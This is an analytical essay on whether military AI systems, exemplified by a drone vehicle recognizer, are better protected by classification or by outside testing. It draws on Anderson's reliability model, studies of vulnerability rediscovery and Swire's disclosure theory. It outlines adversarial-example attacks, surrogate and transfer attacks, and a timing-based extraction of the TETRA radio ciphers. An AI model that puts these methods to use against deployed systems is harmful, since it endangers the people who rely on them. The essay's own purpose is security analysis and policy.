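# Classification versus outside scrutiny in finding vulnerabilities of military AI

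## What is kept secret about a military AI system, and who may test it?

Military AI is mostly software that has learned from examples to do a job in a weapon, a sensor or a headquarters, such as finding vehicles in drone video, sorting radar returns or matching a face from a checkpoint camera. Most of it now uses neural networks, programs whose behavior comes mainly from millions or billions of learned numbers (the model weights) rather than from rules a programmer wrote. These programs fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and an enemy who understands a failure can often cause it on purpose.

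Armed forces that field AI systems have reason to let many people test them, so that flaws are found before an enemy finds them, but they also want to limit access to keep the enemy from learning how the systems work. In the United States, the law limits access through classification, which restricts information to people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work. Classification covers much of what a tester would want to know about a weapon, and most of the academic and company researchers who specialize in attacking neural networks hold no clearance.

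### A drone that looks for vehicles

Suppose an army flies a reconnaissance drone with a camera and an image recognizer. The recognizer is a neural network that draws a box around each vehicle on the ground, labels it "truck" or "tank", and gives the label a confidence score. The operator sees only the boxes whose score is above a set threshold.

Seven things about this drone could be secret, and some would help an enemy more than others. The code, which feeds camera frames to the network and filters what comes out, may contain ordinary software bugs. The model weights are more useful, because anyone who copies them can run the recognizer on a desk computer and try camouflage patterns until one works. The training data show which vehicles, seasons and terrains the training covered, and therefore where the recognizer is likely to be weak. An enemy can use sensor details such as resolution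 and wavelength to work out how big a painted marking must be for the camera to register it. The defenses might include a second sensor that checks the first, or a filter that throws out suspicious patterns, and an attacker who knows which defense is present can prepare for it. Test results show how often the recognizer fails in particular conditions, such as when a tank is under netting at dusk. The list of known flaws would help an enemy most, because they would not have to search for the flaws themselves.

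Some secrets about a military AI system are much harder to keep than others. When an enemy shoots down a drone, whoever recovers the wreck gets the camera, the code and, unless the army encrypted them well, the weights. The army never has to send the training data, the test results or the list of flaws into the field.

### How a program decides what to classify

The levels of secrecy come from a presidential order. Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, made information Confidential if officials can reasonably expect its release to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. The order is still in force: ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) cites it as the source of the current rules. (ISOO is the Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives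 that supervises secrecy rules across the government.)

Information can be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, it falls into one of eight categories, and the classifying official can identify or describe the damage its disclosure could cause. Weapons systems are one category. Another covers the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems" that bear on national security, so an official may classify both how well the recognizer works and how it fails. The ownership condition matters for outside testers, who look for flaws but belong neither to the program that built the system nor to the government's own test offices. If a university group buys a commercial vehicle detector and finds a pattern that keeps it from detecting vehicles, the government does not own that finding, and the order gives officials no ground to classify it, even if the army's recognizer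 has the same weakness.

Each program follows a security classification guide, so officials do not apply the order afresh to every document. The guide goes through the program's information item by item and gives each secret a level, a reason and an end date, normally no more than 25 years off. The Department of Defense's manual for writing these guides, *Original Classification Authority and Writing a Security Classification Guide* (2025), has long lists of items to consider, including accuracy, limitations, resolution, sensitivity, failure rates, input data, countermeasures, and both raw and analyzed test results. Nearly everything about the drone fits somewhere in these lists. But the lists seem designed for missiles (they also include burn rate and propellant mass) and do not name model weights or training data, so whoever writes the drone's guide has to place those by analogy.

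The manual also gives the writer a long list of questions, including whether secrecy can protect a weak spot at all or whether the weakness is inherent in the system. Another is whether to advertise a system's performance as a show of force or hide it to keep its weaknesses hidden too. The manual has a rough scale for choosing the classification level, on which losing one or more primary functions points to Confidential and losing a significant proportion of them points to Secret. The recognizer has only one primary function, so a reliable trick for hiding tanks from it would probably be classified Secret.

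The builder may well have started from a public model and trained it further. Under the manual, officials may not classify an unmodified commercial item, even if it is a critical part of a classified product, but they may classify the fact that the product contains it. This rule appears in the instructions on hardware. If it also applies to software, the public model stays public, but the further-trained weights and the name of the model they came from can be secret. The name is worth hiding because an enemy who learned it would have a good surrogate model, a stand-in on which to prepare attacks.

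Weights can also need protection because a network may retain parts of its training data. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* relays a report by MIT Technology Review that the Pentagon wants companies to train versions of their models on classified information in secure data centers. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that users of such a model might receive information above their clearance. Testers might too, so such a model is hard to show to anyone without a clearance, even if its design is ordinary.

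The 2009 order bars officials from classifying anything to conceal error or inefficiency or to spare an agency embarrassment. Formally, this means they cannot classify a bad test result just to hide it, but enforcement falls mostly to insiders. People with authorized access may challenge a classification. People without access can only request the declassification of specific information and, if refused, eventually appeal to an interagency panel, and it is hard to request a specific test report without knowing that it exists. Outsiders also cannot look up what the drone's guide covers, because the manual does not authorize public release even of unclassified guides. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a memo in which the Pentagon blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" and presented AI as a remedy.

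### Restrictions short of classification

Outsiders still cannot see much of the unclassified information. Some of it is controlled unclassified information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to safeguard. The drone's maintenance manuals might be an example. A contractor's engineers can handle this information without a clearance, but only under certain conditions. ISOO (2026) requires agencies to tell the main contractor which information is controlled, how to mark and store it, how to contest the label, and what the penalties for misuse are.

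The rules also limit which tools testers can use. In a March notice, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into any AI system connected to the internet or to infrastructure outside the agency's control. A government tester therefore may not paste the drone's restricted code into a commercial chatbot to look for bugs, which is now one of the quicker ways to find them.

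Export control restricts access by nationality. Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which the State Department administers, technical data about a weapon may not go to a foreign person without a license. Showing the data to a foreign graduate student in an American laboratory counts as an export. Published research is exempt. Because machine learning is such an international field, the license requirement alone can exclude much of a university group from work on an unclassified military model.

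The contractor may also treat the weights and training data as trade secrets, in which case even the government holds only what its contract provides for.

### White boxes, black boxes and hired attackers

How much a tester can do depends on the kind of access they have. White-box testers see the model's weights and design, so they can calculate how a small change to each pixel of an image would shift the recognizer's score, and use those calculations step by step to find a damaging change quickly. Black-box testers can only submit images and see the boxes and scores that come back, so they have to search by trial and error. Access can also be partial, such as the design without the weights. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, found little consensus about which kinds of access are necessary or sufficient to make sense of an AI model.

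These testers often look for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose so that the model misclassifies them. For example, a pattern painted on a truck's roof might push the score for "truck" below the drone's threshold, while any soldier would still see a truck. In symbols, if f is the recognizer and x is an image it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an alteration δ, small enough to be practical, such that f(x + δ) is wrong.

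An enemy may have more or less access to a military AI system than its testers do. An enemy who has never captured a drone has less than black-box access, because they can't see the model's scores. They must rely on a transfer attack, which is prepared on a surrogate model and then used on the real target. An enemy who has recovered a wrecked drone and can read the model's weights has white-box access. A test that assumes the first kind of enemy gives little assurance against the second.

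Organizations can arrange for people to test their systems in several ways. A red team is a group with authority to attack a system as an enemy would, and it may attack the radio link or the operator as well as the model. A bug bounty pays outsiders for each valid flaw they report within a stated scope. A vulnerability disclosure program is a standing channel through which anyone may legally report flaws, usually without pay. In civilian practice, a report normally leads to what Hall and colleagues describe as coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the owner privately and publishes after a delay that leaves time for repairs. The owner of a classified system can accept the private report but may be unable to allow publication, which will matter to finders whose careers depend on publishing.

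### The ladder of testers

Under the 2009 order, a person can see classified information only with a favorable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that information. The last condition keeps out many people who meet the other two, such as a cleared radar engineer who has no need to know the drone's test results. Researchers also cannot apply for a clearance on their own, since an agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor them. For secrets under exceptional threat, the order also allows special access programs, which add further conditions and keep the number of people with access small.

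These rules sort possible testers of the drone roughly as follows.

| Tester | In the drone's case | What they may normally see |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The contractor's engineers and the military program office | Most or all of it: code, weights, training data, sensor details, defenses, results, known flaws |
| Government test offices | The service's test command and, for large programs, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | The finished system, its requirements and its results; weights and training data if the contract gives the government rights to them |
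| Cleared testers | University or company researchers with clearances, working under contract | Whatever the sponsor decides they need, up to white-box access |
| Vetted outsiders without clearances | Hackers who have passed an identity or background check | Unclassified systems within a stated scope, mostly as black boxes |
| The public | Anyone | Published research, public websites, commercial products similar to the drone's parts; of the drone itself, almost nothing |

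The people who know the most about a military AI system are few, and they include its builder, whose contract depends on a good result. Outsiders are numerous and have no stake in the program, but they have little to examine. Testers with security clearances are the obvious compromise, and the Pentagon's SABER program, which assembles red teams for battlefield AI, is trying this approach.

Congress has recently given the Defense Department more responsibility for securing and testing its own AI. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), an AI safety organization's summary of the annual defense act, describes an order for a department-wide policy on the security of AI models, with standards for testing and auditing and protections against tampering and data leakage. The act also sets a deadline of June 2026 for a team to assess and oversee the models the Pentagon develops and buys,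 according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). The House Armed Services Committee has since included an AI incident and vulnerability reporting program in its draft of the next act.

### Two maxims

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The telegraph had multiplied the messages armies sent, and they needed ciphers that soldiers could use in the field without bulky codebooks that the enemy could capture. His second rule was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version, called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key, a short secret that the users can change at any time. In 1949 the American mathematician Claude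 Shannon reduced this to the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used". A former official at the National Security Agency's computer security center said the assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

Neither man's rule requires publication. Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, because the attacker must first work out what it is. They object to security by obscurity, meaning reliance on a secret design as the main protection, and add that a flaw exists whether or not anyone has announced it.

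Soldiers are taught to keep secrets. American posters of the Second World War warned that "loose lips might sink ships", and the classification manual reflects the same concern. Its questions include whether stating the performance a system has attained would help hostile intelligence or prompt countermeasures. Most armies see no conflict between secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle for ciphers. They design ciphers to stay secure even if the enemy learns how they work, and many keep the designs secret anyway.

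It is harder to have both with the drone. The recognizer's weights are the closest thing it has to a key, but they are large, slow to retrain, and stored on every aircraft that might crash in enemy territory. If nobody can yet build a recognizer that stays reliable once the enemy knows its design, then secrecy is part of the drone's protection. But if an enemy can find the flaws without the design, by working on surrogate models, secrecy mainly turns away people who would have reported them. Researchers have built formal models of when disclosure helps the defender. For military AI, these come down to comparing how much hiding the design slows the enemy's search for flaws with how much it slows everyone else's.

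## When does secrecy protect a system better than outside scrutiny?

In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge University, proved that in an idealized world a system is equally secure whether its design is open or secret. Opening the design helps attackers and testers find flaws faster by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Anderson meant the result as a tool for finding out what does matter, though some people took it as a claim that open-source software, whose code anyone may read, is no safer than closed software. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* compares the result to a theorem about auctions, under which all well-behaved auction formats raise the same revenue on average. When European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, Britain and Denmark raised huge sums and the Netherlands and Austria very little, because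 real bidders broke the theorem's assumptions. The theorem helps auction designers see which assumptions to worry about.

### Why the two effects cancel

The proof rests on reliability growth theory, which describes how software becomes more dependable as people test and repair it. Testers find the most obvious flaws first. In ten minutes, they might find a flaw that causes a failure every ten minutes, and in another half hour, they might find one that causes a failure every 42 minutes. Each later flaw tends to take longer to find than the one before.

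Each flaw has a rate ε, the average number of times it would turn up per hour of random searching. A flaw with ε = 0.01 turns up about once in 100 hours. The chance that testers have not found a flaw after t hours is e^(−εt), which for ε = 0.01 is 37% after 100 hours and under 1% after 500.

The failure rate of the whole system is the sum of the rates of all the flaws that remain. Anderson, Robert Brady and Robin Ball showed that in a large program, after long testing, this sum settles close to K/t, where K is a constant that depends on how good the code was to begin with (a lower K means better code). The result depends on how common flaws of each kind are. In a well-tested program, the number of flaws with rates near ε is roughly proportional to K/ε, so rare flaws are more numerous than frequent ones. Multiplying each flaw's rate by the number of such flaws and by their chance of survival,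 and adding up, gives

∫ ε · (K/ε) · e^(−εt) dε = K ∫ e^(−εt) dε = K/t.

The ε's cancel because there are enough rare flaws to offset how seldom each one causes a failure. Doubling the total testing time therefore halves the failure rate, and each further halving takes twice as much additional testing as the last.

If only security failures count, K/t is roughly the number of usable flaws an attacker can expect to find per hour of searching. Measured discovery rates do fall slowly. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) describes the decline as a power law, as K/t is, with a fat tail, so some flaws surface only after a very long time. Anderson also cites work by Eric Rescorla on public bug databases, where the decline was so slow that the true rate might have been constant.

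Now suppose that the owner hides the design and that a searcher without it needs λ times as much effort to find each flaw. Anderson quotes a suggestion by Norman Fenton and Martin Neil that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems.

Secrecy makes the system λ times safer if the testers have the design for all of their t hours and only the attacker lacks it. The testers remove as many flaws as before, but the attacker finds the remaining ones λ times more slowly, at a rate of K/(λt).

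If the testers also lacked the design, their t hours of testing found only as many flaws as t/λ hours with full access would have. Someone with the design would then find the remaining flaws at a rate of K ÷ (t/λ), or λK/t. The attacker lacks the design and works λ times more slowly, so the rate is K/t, the same as when everyone has the design.

A classified weapon is usually closer to the case where secrecy protects a system better than outside scrutiny, because the builder's engineers have the code and the model weights and the enemy, at least at first, has neither.

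### How much outside help would make up for publication?

Suppose insiders have tested the drone's vehicle recognizer with full access for t hours. While the design stays secret, the enemy finds flaws at a rate of K/(λt). If the army publishes the design, that rate jumps to K/t, then falls to K/(t + s) after outsiders have added s hours of testing. Publication leaves the army better off only if t + s is greater than λt, so the outsiders must add more than (λ − 1)t hours.

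With t = 2,000 hours (about one engineer's working year) and λ = 5, the enemy's rate before publication is K/10,000. Publication raises it to K/2,000. Outsiders must then spend more than 8,000 hours searching before the recognizer is safer than it was before publication, and the enemy can use the published design in its own search throughout that time.

A popular product could easily attract that much work. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) counted 1,297 outsiders who had reported security flaws in the stable releases of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The work would take each of them a little over six hours. A tank recognizer has no comparable pool of outsiders, though it might interest academic researchers who want a real target.

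The army could also keep the design secret and show it to a few more people. Suppose cleared testers add 2,000 hours with full access. If nothing leaks, the enemy's rate falls from K/10,000 to K/20,000. But suppose that bringing in these testers creates a 10% chance that the enemy gets the whole design, in which case the rate is K/4,000. The average is then

0.9 × K/20,000 + 0.1 × K/4,000 = 0.00007K,

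which is still 30% below the original 0.0001K. At a 25% chance of a leak, the average is back to 0.0001K and the gain has vanished. In general, c hours of cleared testing are worth having as long as the chance of a leak is below c/((λ − 1)t).

Both thresholds depend heavily on λ. The figures below assume 2,000 hours of insider testing, plus 2,000 hours of cleared testing in the last column.

| Difficulty factor λ | Outside hours needed to make up for publication | Leak chance at which cleared testing stops helping |
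|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,000 | 50% |
| 5 | 8,000 | 25% |
| 20 | 38,000 | about 5% |
| 100 | 198,000 | about 1% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates. The hours and leak chances are invented, and the range of 3 to 5 for λ comes from ordinary software. How often cleared testers leak is a separate factual question.

The starting point also favors secrecy by assuming that a design shared only with insiders never reaches the enemy. Spies can recruit insiders, and the enemy can recover crashed drones. If the enemy has a 20% chance of getting the design despite secrecy, the average rate with insider testing alone is 0.00018K instead of 0.0001K, and outsiders need to add only about 3,600 hours of testing to make up for publication. If the enemy is certain to capture a drone and read everything in it, secrecy provides no protection, and even the first hour of outside testing is a gain.

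Outsiders can also test a system without seeing its design. Each of their hours is then worth only 1/λ of a full-access hour, but the enemy still has to work without the design too. By the same formulas, 8,000 black-box hours would bring the enemy's rate down to K/18,000, while 8,000 hours after publication would only bring it back to K/10,000. On these assumptions, publication makes sense only if it attracts many more hours than black-box testing would. Anderson points out that tens of thousands of customers may try an early version of commercial software without seeing the code. Even with λ as high as 100, he expects their combined testing to soon outweigh what a few dozen engineers with the code had done before.

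### Where real systems depart from the theorem

Anderson's result holds only if a system has enough flaws for statistical reasoning to apply. The flaws must also be independent, searchers must find them at random, and someone must repair each one as soon as it is found. Real systems violate these conditions in several ways, some of which favor secrecy.

Slow repair weakens the case for outside testers. Anderson reports that IBM used to fix a flaw in its mainframe software only the eighth time customers reported it. He also describes a vendor that spent the whole grace period before publication arguing over which department was to blame. If a program repairs only half of the flaws that testers report, they need 16,000 hours to achieve what took 8,000 in the example. A weapons program that must recertify its software after every change may repair an even smaller share. For a neural network,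 it is also unclear whether repairing flaws leaves fewer to find.

Flaws can also be related, so that one discovery leads to many. Banks protect cash-machine PINs with special processors whose designs were obscure for about 20 years and drew little interest from outside the payment industry. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, more soon followed, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. Obscurity had kept away both attackers and the people who might have found the problem while it was cheap to fix. Related flaws sometimes help the defender, as when programmers develop a tool that blocks a whole class of errors.

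Secrecy has an advantage when a new kind of attack appears. K/t describes a system after long testing, so it does not hold just after such an attack emerges. Anyone can check an open design for the new weakness right away, but an attacker facing a closed design has to build test cases first. The delay may give the defender time to fix the weakness. This matters for neural networks because researchers keep publishing new ways to attack them.

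The number of flaws found also depends on who does the testing. Anderson argues that hostile testers are much more effective than evaluators paid by the vendor. In the early 1990s the broadcaster Sky encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek*, and German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the encryption. Testers also differ in habits and skills, so a program that seems very reliable after one tester has worked on it may quickly show several flaws when a second takes over. For both reasons, an hour of testing by an outsider finds more flaws than another hour by the same insiders. However, having more users does not guarantee that more flaws are found. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users as the open-source system Linux, yet both had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year when Anderson wrote.

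Openness can also improve the code before anyone tests it, because programmers who expect strangers to read their work may take more care. That means a lower K in the formula.

For a weapon, the most worrying departure may be that attackers can concentrate on one component. Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the first version of the argument, compares them to bandits in the Wild West, who can pick one bank while the sheriff must guard them all. Volunteers mostly fix failures that annoy them, so they are unlikely to study a dull component, such as a card reader driver, as hard as an enemy government might.

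Anderson adds an extreme case, a system with a million flaws, each of which turns up once in a billion hours. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who spends a million hours finds about 1,000 flaws, which gives roughly a 0.1% chance of having removed the one the attacker will use. The 8,000 hours of outside scrutiny from the earlier example would remove about eight of the million flaws, while secrecy with λ = 5 would lengthen the attacker's search from 1,000 hours to 5,000. Secrecy protects this system much better because the flaws are so numerous and so rare that testing removes very few of them.

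### Do testers and enemies find the same flaws?

Existing evidence partly shows how close real software comes to this extreme case. Repairing the flaws that testers find hinders attackers only if they would have used the same flaws, so a tester can work for years without hindering an attacker if the two rarely find the same ones. The usual measure of this overlap is the rediscovery rate, the share of known but unpublished flaws that someone else finds independently in a given period.

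The RAND Corporation, a research institute with historic ties to the American military, estimated this rediscovery rate in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). Its researchers had access to data from 2002 to 2016 on zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws the software's maker does not know about. CyberScoop reported that others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and about 40% after 14 years. In *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a conference presentation that included the RAND results, Herr and Ablon (2017) give an average life of 6.9 years for such a flaw and its exploit. They warn that the rediscovery rate can change a great deal with the interval chosen.

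*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported a higher figure the same year. It examined more than 2,600 flaws in browsers, the Android phone system and a widely used encryption library, and found that more than one party had independently reported 12.7% of them. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. These are the corrected numbers. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged that the Chrome data in the first version had mistakenly included duplicates generated by Google's automated testing system and repeat reports from the same person.

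The two studies measured slightly different things. RAND followed secret flaws over fixed periods, while Herr and colleagues counted flaws reported to vendors, who were trying to repair them. Once a vendor repairs a flaw, a second person has little chance to report it. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

Later and larger data from browsers show somewhat lower rediscovery rates. Atefi and colleagues analyzed 25,358 reports for Chromium and 6,066 for Firefox, up to September 2022. In the stable releases that most people use, outsiders or staff had rediscovered 8.63% of the flaws in Chromium and 9.27% in Firefox. In the development releases, which mostly testers use, the shares were 4.26% and 12.37%. Andy Ozment's earlier study of Microsoft's security bulletins found a rate of just under 8%, based on only 14 rediscovered flaws.

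Anderson's formula predicts low rates like these for software that people have already searched thoroughly, so they may not mean that outside testing is of little use. If searchers have put in t hours and then add s more, the chance that they find the particular flaw an attacker has just found is s/(t + s). A rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would mean that a year's searching adds about 6% to all the effective effort before it. If searchers kept up that pace for 14 years, they would find about 46% of the original stockpile. RAND found about 40%, which is closer to that figure than to the 56% that a constant 5.7% chance each year would have given. The formula fits RAND's result fairly well, though the comparison is rough because programmers kept changing the software and the amount of searching surely varied.

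New testers could help more with a military recognizer than with a widely studied system, because few people have searched it for flaws. If everyone searched in the same way, then after 2,000 hours of insider testing, another 2,000 hours with the same access would catch half of the flaws the enemy was about to find. A low rediscovery rate in a browser that thousands of people have studied for years is therefore weak evidence of how useful new testers would be to a secret program.

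Atefi and colleagues found, however, that outsiders and staff reported significantly different kinds of flaws. In Chromium, staff most often reported errors in which a program reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outsiders most often reported errors in which a program uses memory it has already given up. This is a good reason to invite outsiders, because they do not merely repeat the staff's work.

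The same study found that real attackers differed from both. All the Chromium flaws that attackers were known to have exploited affected stable releases, compared with 78.9% of those outsiders reported. In Firefox, attackers most often exploited a component that outsiders rarely reported on. The study identified only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, so the details are uncertain. Still, if only half of the outsiders' work concerns the kinds of flaws an enemy would use, the army needs twice as many hours from them.

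AI tools have recently made duplicate reports of flaws much more common in some places. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux system. Tarreau said the list had gone from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. He also said that duplicate reports from different people now arrived daily, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

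People who use different tools may find different flaws. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test in which the company Echo had three AI models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, search the same three open-source projects with the same framework. After Echo removed false alarms and repeats, 121 possible issues remained. Only one of these was found by all three models, and 100 were found by just one model. An army that searches its code with the same tools as its enemy can probably remove many of the flaws the enemy would find, but with different tools it may miss most of them.

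### How attackers learn a secret design

A secret loses value as attackers learn it, but Anderson treats λ as a fixed number. Peter Swire, an American law professor and former White House privacy official, studied when secrets lose their value. He started from two slogans, the security engineers' "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships", and tried to work out when each is right.

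Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes Swire's 2004 article, which sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they would help attackers and how much they would help defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the information is already easy to find | Open source: attackers gain little, and many people can improve the defense |
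| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military and intelligence: keep the secret | Information sharing: tell the defenders who need it, and try not to tell anyone else |

Different facts about the drone belong in different cells. Its general shape belongs in the public-domain cell once someone has photographed it. Disclosing a painted pattern that hides trucks from the recognizer would help the enemy a great deal, and few people outside the army could do anything about the weakness, so the pattern belongs in the military cell. If allied armies use the same recognizer, the pattern moves to the information-sharing cell, because those armies need a warning.

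Swire puts most military secrets in the military cell because an army can fix things without telling the public. It knows who its defenders are, can check their identity, and can order them to install a repair. A company with millions of customers can't do this, because any message that reaches all of them will reach attackers too. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks on flaws disclosed fully to the public started sooner, and spread faster and further, than attacks on flaws disclosed in a limited way. That is an argument against publishing an unrepaired flaw, but not against reporting it privately to the owner.

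How long a secret remains useful also depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how well they can share what they learn. Swire (2001) sets out these three variables in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory. His example is a pit covered with leaves. The first intruder may well fall in, but later ones will walk around it if they saw or heard what happened. Attackers can probe mass-market software thousands of times at almost no cost and post the results online, so a hidden trap in it soon stops working.

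Many physical attacks are rare and expensive. Swire gives the example of an air-defense system with five control centers, where an attacker might have to destroy three in a particular order. Small probes would not reveal that sequence, and nobody can rehearse the full attack. A defender can also limit what attackers learn from earlier attempts by moving hidden pits used as traps, or by shipping software in many slightly different versions so that a trick that works on one copy may fail on another.

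Swire concludes that secrecy keeps its value for surveillance even when attackers can try as often as they like. An intruder who falls into a pit learns where it is, but an intruder can walk past a hidden camera a hundred times without discovering it. Much military AI is surveillance in this sense. If a driver paints a pattern on the roof of a truck and no strike follows, the driver can't tell whether the recognizer missed the truck or the operator saw it and decided to wait.

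The secret lasts only as long as the defender's actions don't reveal it. In the First World War, British intelligence decoded a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. The British wanted the Americans to know, but took great care to make the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government so that the Germans would not change their code. An army that shells every vehicle its drones find has a harder time hiding what the drones can see, because an enemy could send out ten trucks with different markings and note which survive.

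In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack doubted that defenders can judge how much attackers learn from each attempt. A defender who underestimates this will make bad decisions, perhaps by assuming an attacker will need weeks to work something out. Swire agreed that this is often hard to estimate, and named surveillance as the one clear exception.

Swire's own draft also warns that in wartime, a defender should assume that the enemy will go to great lengths and already knows about any flaw the defender knows about. This partly conflicts with the view that military settings favor secrecy. An army can still hide the design to slow the enemy's search for flaws, as long as it repairs every flaw it finds instead of leaving known ones in place and counting on nobody noticing.

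Swire argued that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, since they face no competitors. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* outlines his 2006 sequel, which has a section on how weak the constraints on government secrecy are. An agency may therefore be tempted to put a fact in the military cell because disclosure would be embarrassing, even if disclosure would help defenders more than attackers.

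### A captured copy

Swire posted the 2004 article to Full Disclosure, a mailing list for security researchers, and asked for comments. Dave Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, called it "academic fluff" by someone who had never written an exploit, and objected to its comparisons with the physical world. He pointed out that people notice when someone steals a chair but may never know that someone has broken into their computer.

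Swire (2004) asked Aitel what was wrong with the argument, since it had emphasized that a secret is much easier to uncover when an attacker can try repeatedly. Aitel replied that they meant different things by "attack". To a security researcher, attacking a program usually means studying a copy on one's own machine, where the program's owner can't see it. The researcher can restore the copy to an earlier state after every failed attempt, so hidden traps don't work. Swire countered that attackers sometimes can't get a copy, such as when the program runs only on someone else's computer. Aitel agreed that attacks on web applications can be like this, but considered them one of very few exceptions.

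Whether secrecy protects the drone better depends on what the enemy can test against. While the recognizer exists only on the army's aircraft and computers, the enemy has to test by driving trucks under the drones, and learns little each time. Once it recovers the weights from a wreck, it is in the position Aitel described and can fail a million times without anyone noticing. A surrogate model would also let it test in private, without needing a crashed drone, although how well attacks developed on the surrogate work against the actual recognizer depends on how neural networks behave.

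Another reader on the list, Barry Fitzgerald, thought that Swire had exaggerated the conflict between soldiers and open-source programmers. Advocates of open software mostly demand access to programs that they receive and run. No member of the public owns a Trident missile, so keeping its design secret does not violate their principles. Fitzgerald is right about the principles, but an army that wants outsiders to test the missile still has a problem, because nobody outside the program has a copy.

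### Why keys make better secrets

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten thought that Swire's comparison slightly missed the point of the engineers' slogan. In *Security by Obscurity*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he wrote that nobody can avoid secrets altogether, so the important choice is which secrets to rely on. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security should rely on the secrecy of the key alone, and Felten gave two reasons why a key is a better secret than an algorithm.

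Users can easily have different keys in different places and change them often, so a stolen key exposes only some of the messages. An algorithm is much harder to vary, and a leak exposes everyone who uses it. Engineers can also measure the strength of a random key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and they can calculate how long it would take to try them all, but not how long an enemy will need to guess an algorithm.

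Felten did not think the military's reliance on secrecy was foolish. An army can't protect a troopship with encryption, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. Cryptographers have more options, so they can be more selective about what they keep secret.

The recognizer's weights fail both of Felten's tests. First, they are slow to replace, and one wreck exposes every drone that carries the same weights. Second, nobody can calculate how long an enemy without the weights would need to find a pattern that hides a truck, so nobody knows how much protection their secrecy provides. Shipping many different versions, as Swire suggests, would help with the first problem if a pattern that fools one version usually failed against the others. The army still would not know how long an enemy would need to defeat any single version.

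## What does the history of secret and open ciphers show?

Armies have designed ciphers in secret for centuries, and academics have designed them in public since the 1970s. A few secret designs later became public, so outsiders could check how well the designers had done. No other technology has such a long record of both approaches, with evidence of who found which flaws and how long it took.

A cipher uses a key to scramble a message, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work of trying every possible key. Cryptographers call a cipher broken as soon as someone finds a method faster than trying every key. That method may still be far too slow to use, so many published breaks never put anyone's messages in danger.

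### The TETRA radio ciphers

TETRA is a European standard for two-way radio. Police forces, armies, railways, ports and power companies use it in more than 100 countries. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued it in 1995 and published most of it, but showed the ciphers only to approved parties who signed nondisclosure agreements. The cipher TEA1 was for general use, TEA2 for European emergency services, and TEA3 for emergency services elsewhere. All three take an 80-bit key.

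For more than 20 years, nobody published a thorough analysis of these ciphers. Then Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), of the Dutch security company Midnight Blue, described in *All cops are broadcasting* how they had extracted the ciphers from an ordinary Motorola radio. A bug in the radio's serial connection let them run their own code on its main processor. They could then reach the signal processor, because the protections between the two were switched off. The ciphers were stored in a secure area of that chip, encrypted with a key the researchers could not read. But decryption took slightly longer when the chip had to fetch certain table entries from slower memory, so they worked out the key by timing many decryptions.

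Once Midnight Blue could read TEA1, they saw that its first step reduces the 80-bit key to 32 bits. That leaves about 4.3 billion possible keys, and a consumer graphics card searched them all in about 52 seconds. At the same speed, searching all 80-bit keys would take more than 400 million years. The attacker only has to listen, so the victims cannot detect the attack. Some replied that 32 bits may have been enough in the 1990s, so Midnight Blue ran the attack on a laptop from 1998.

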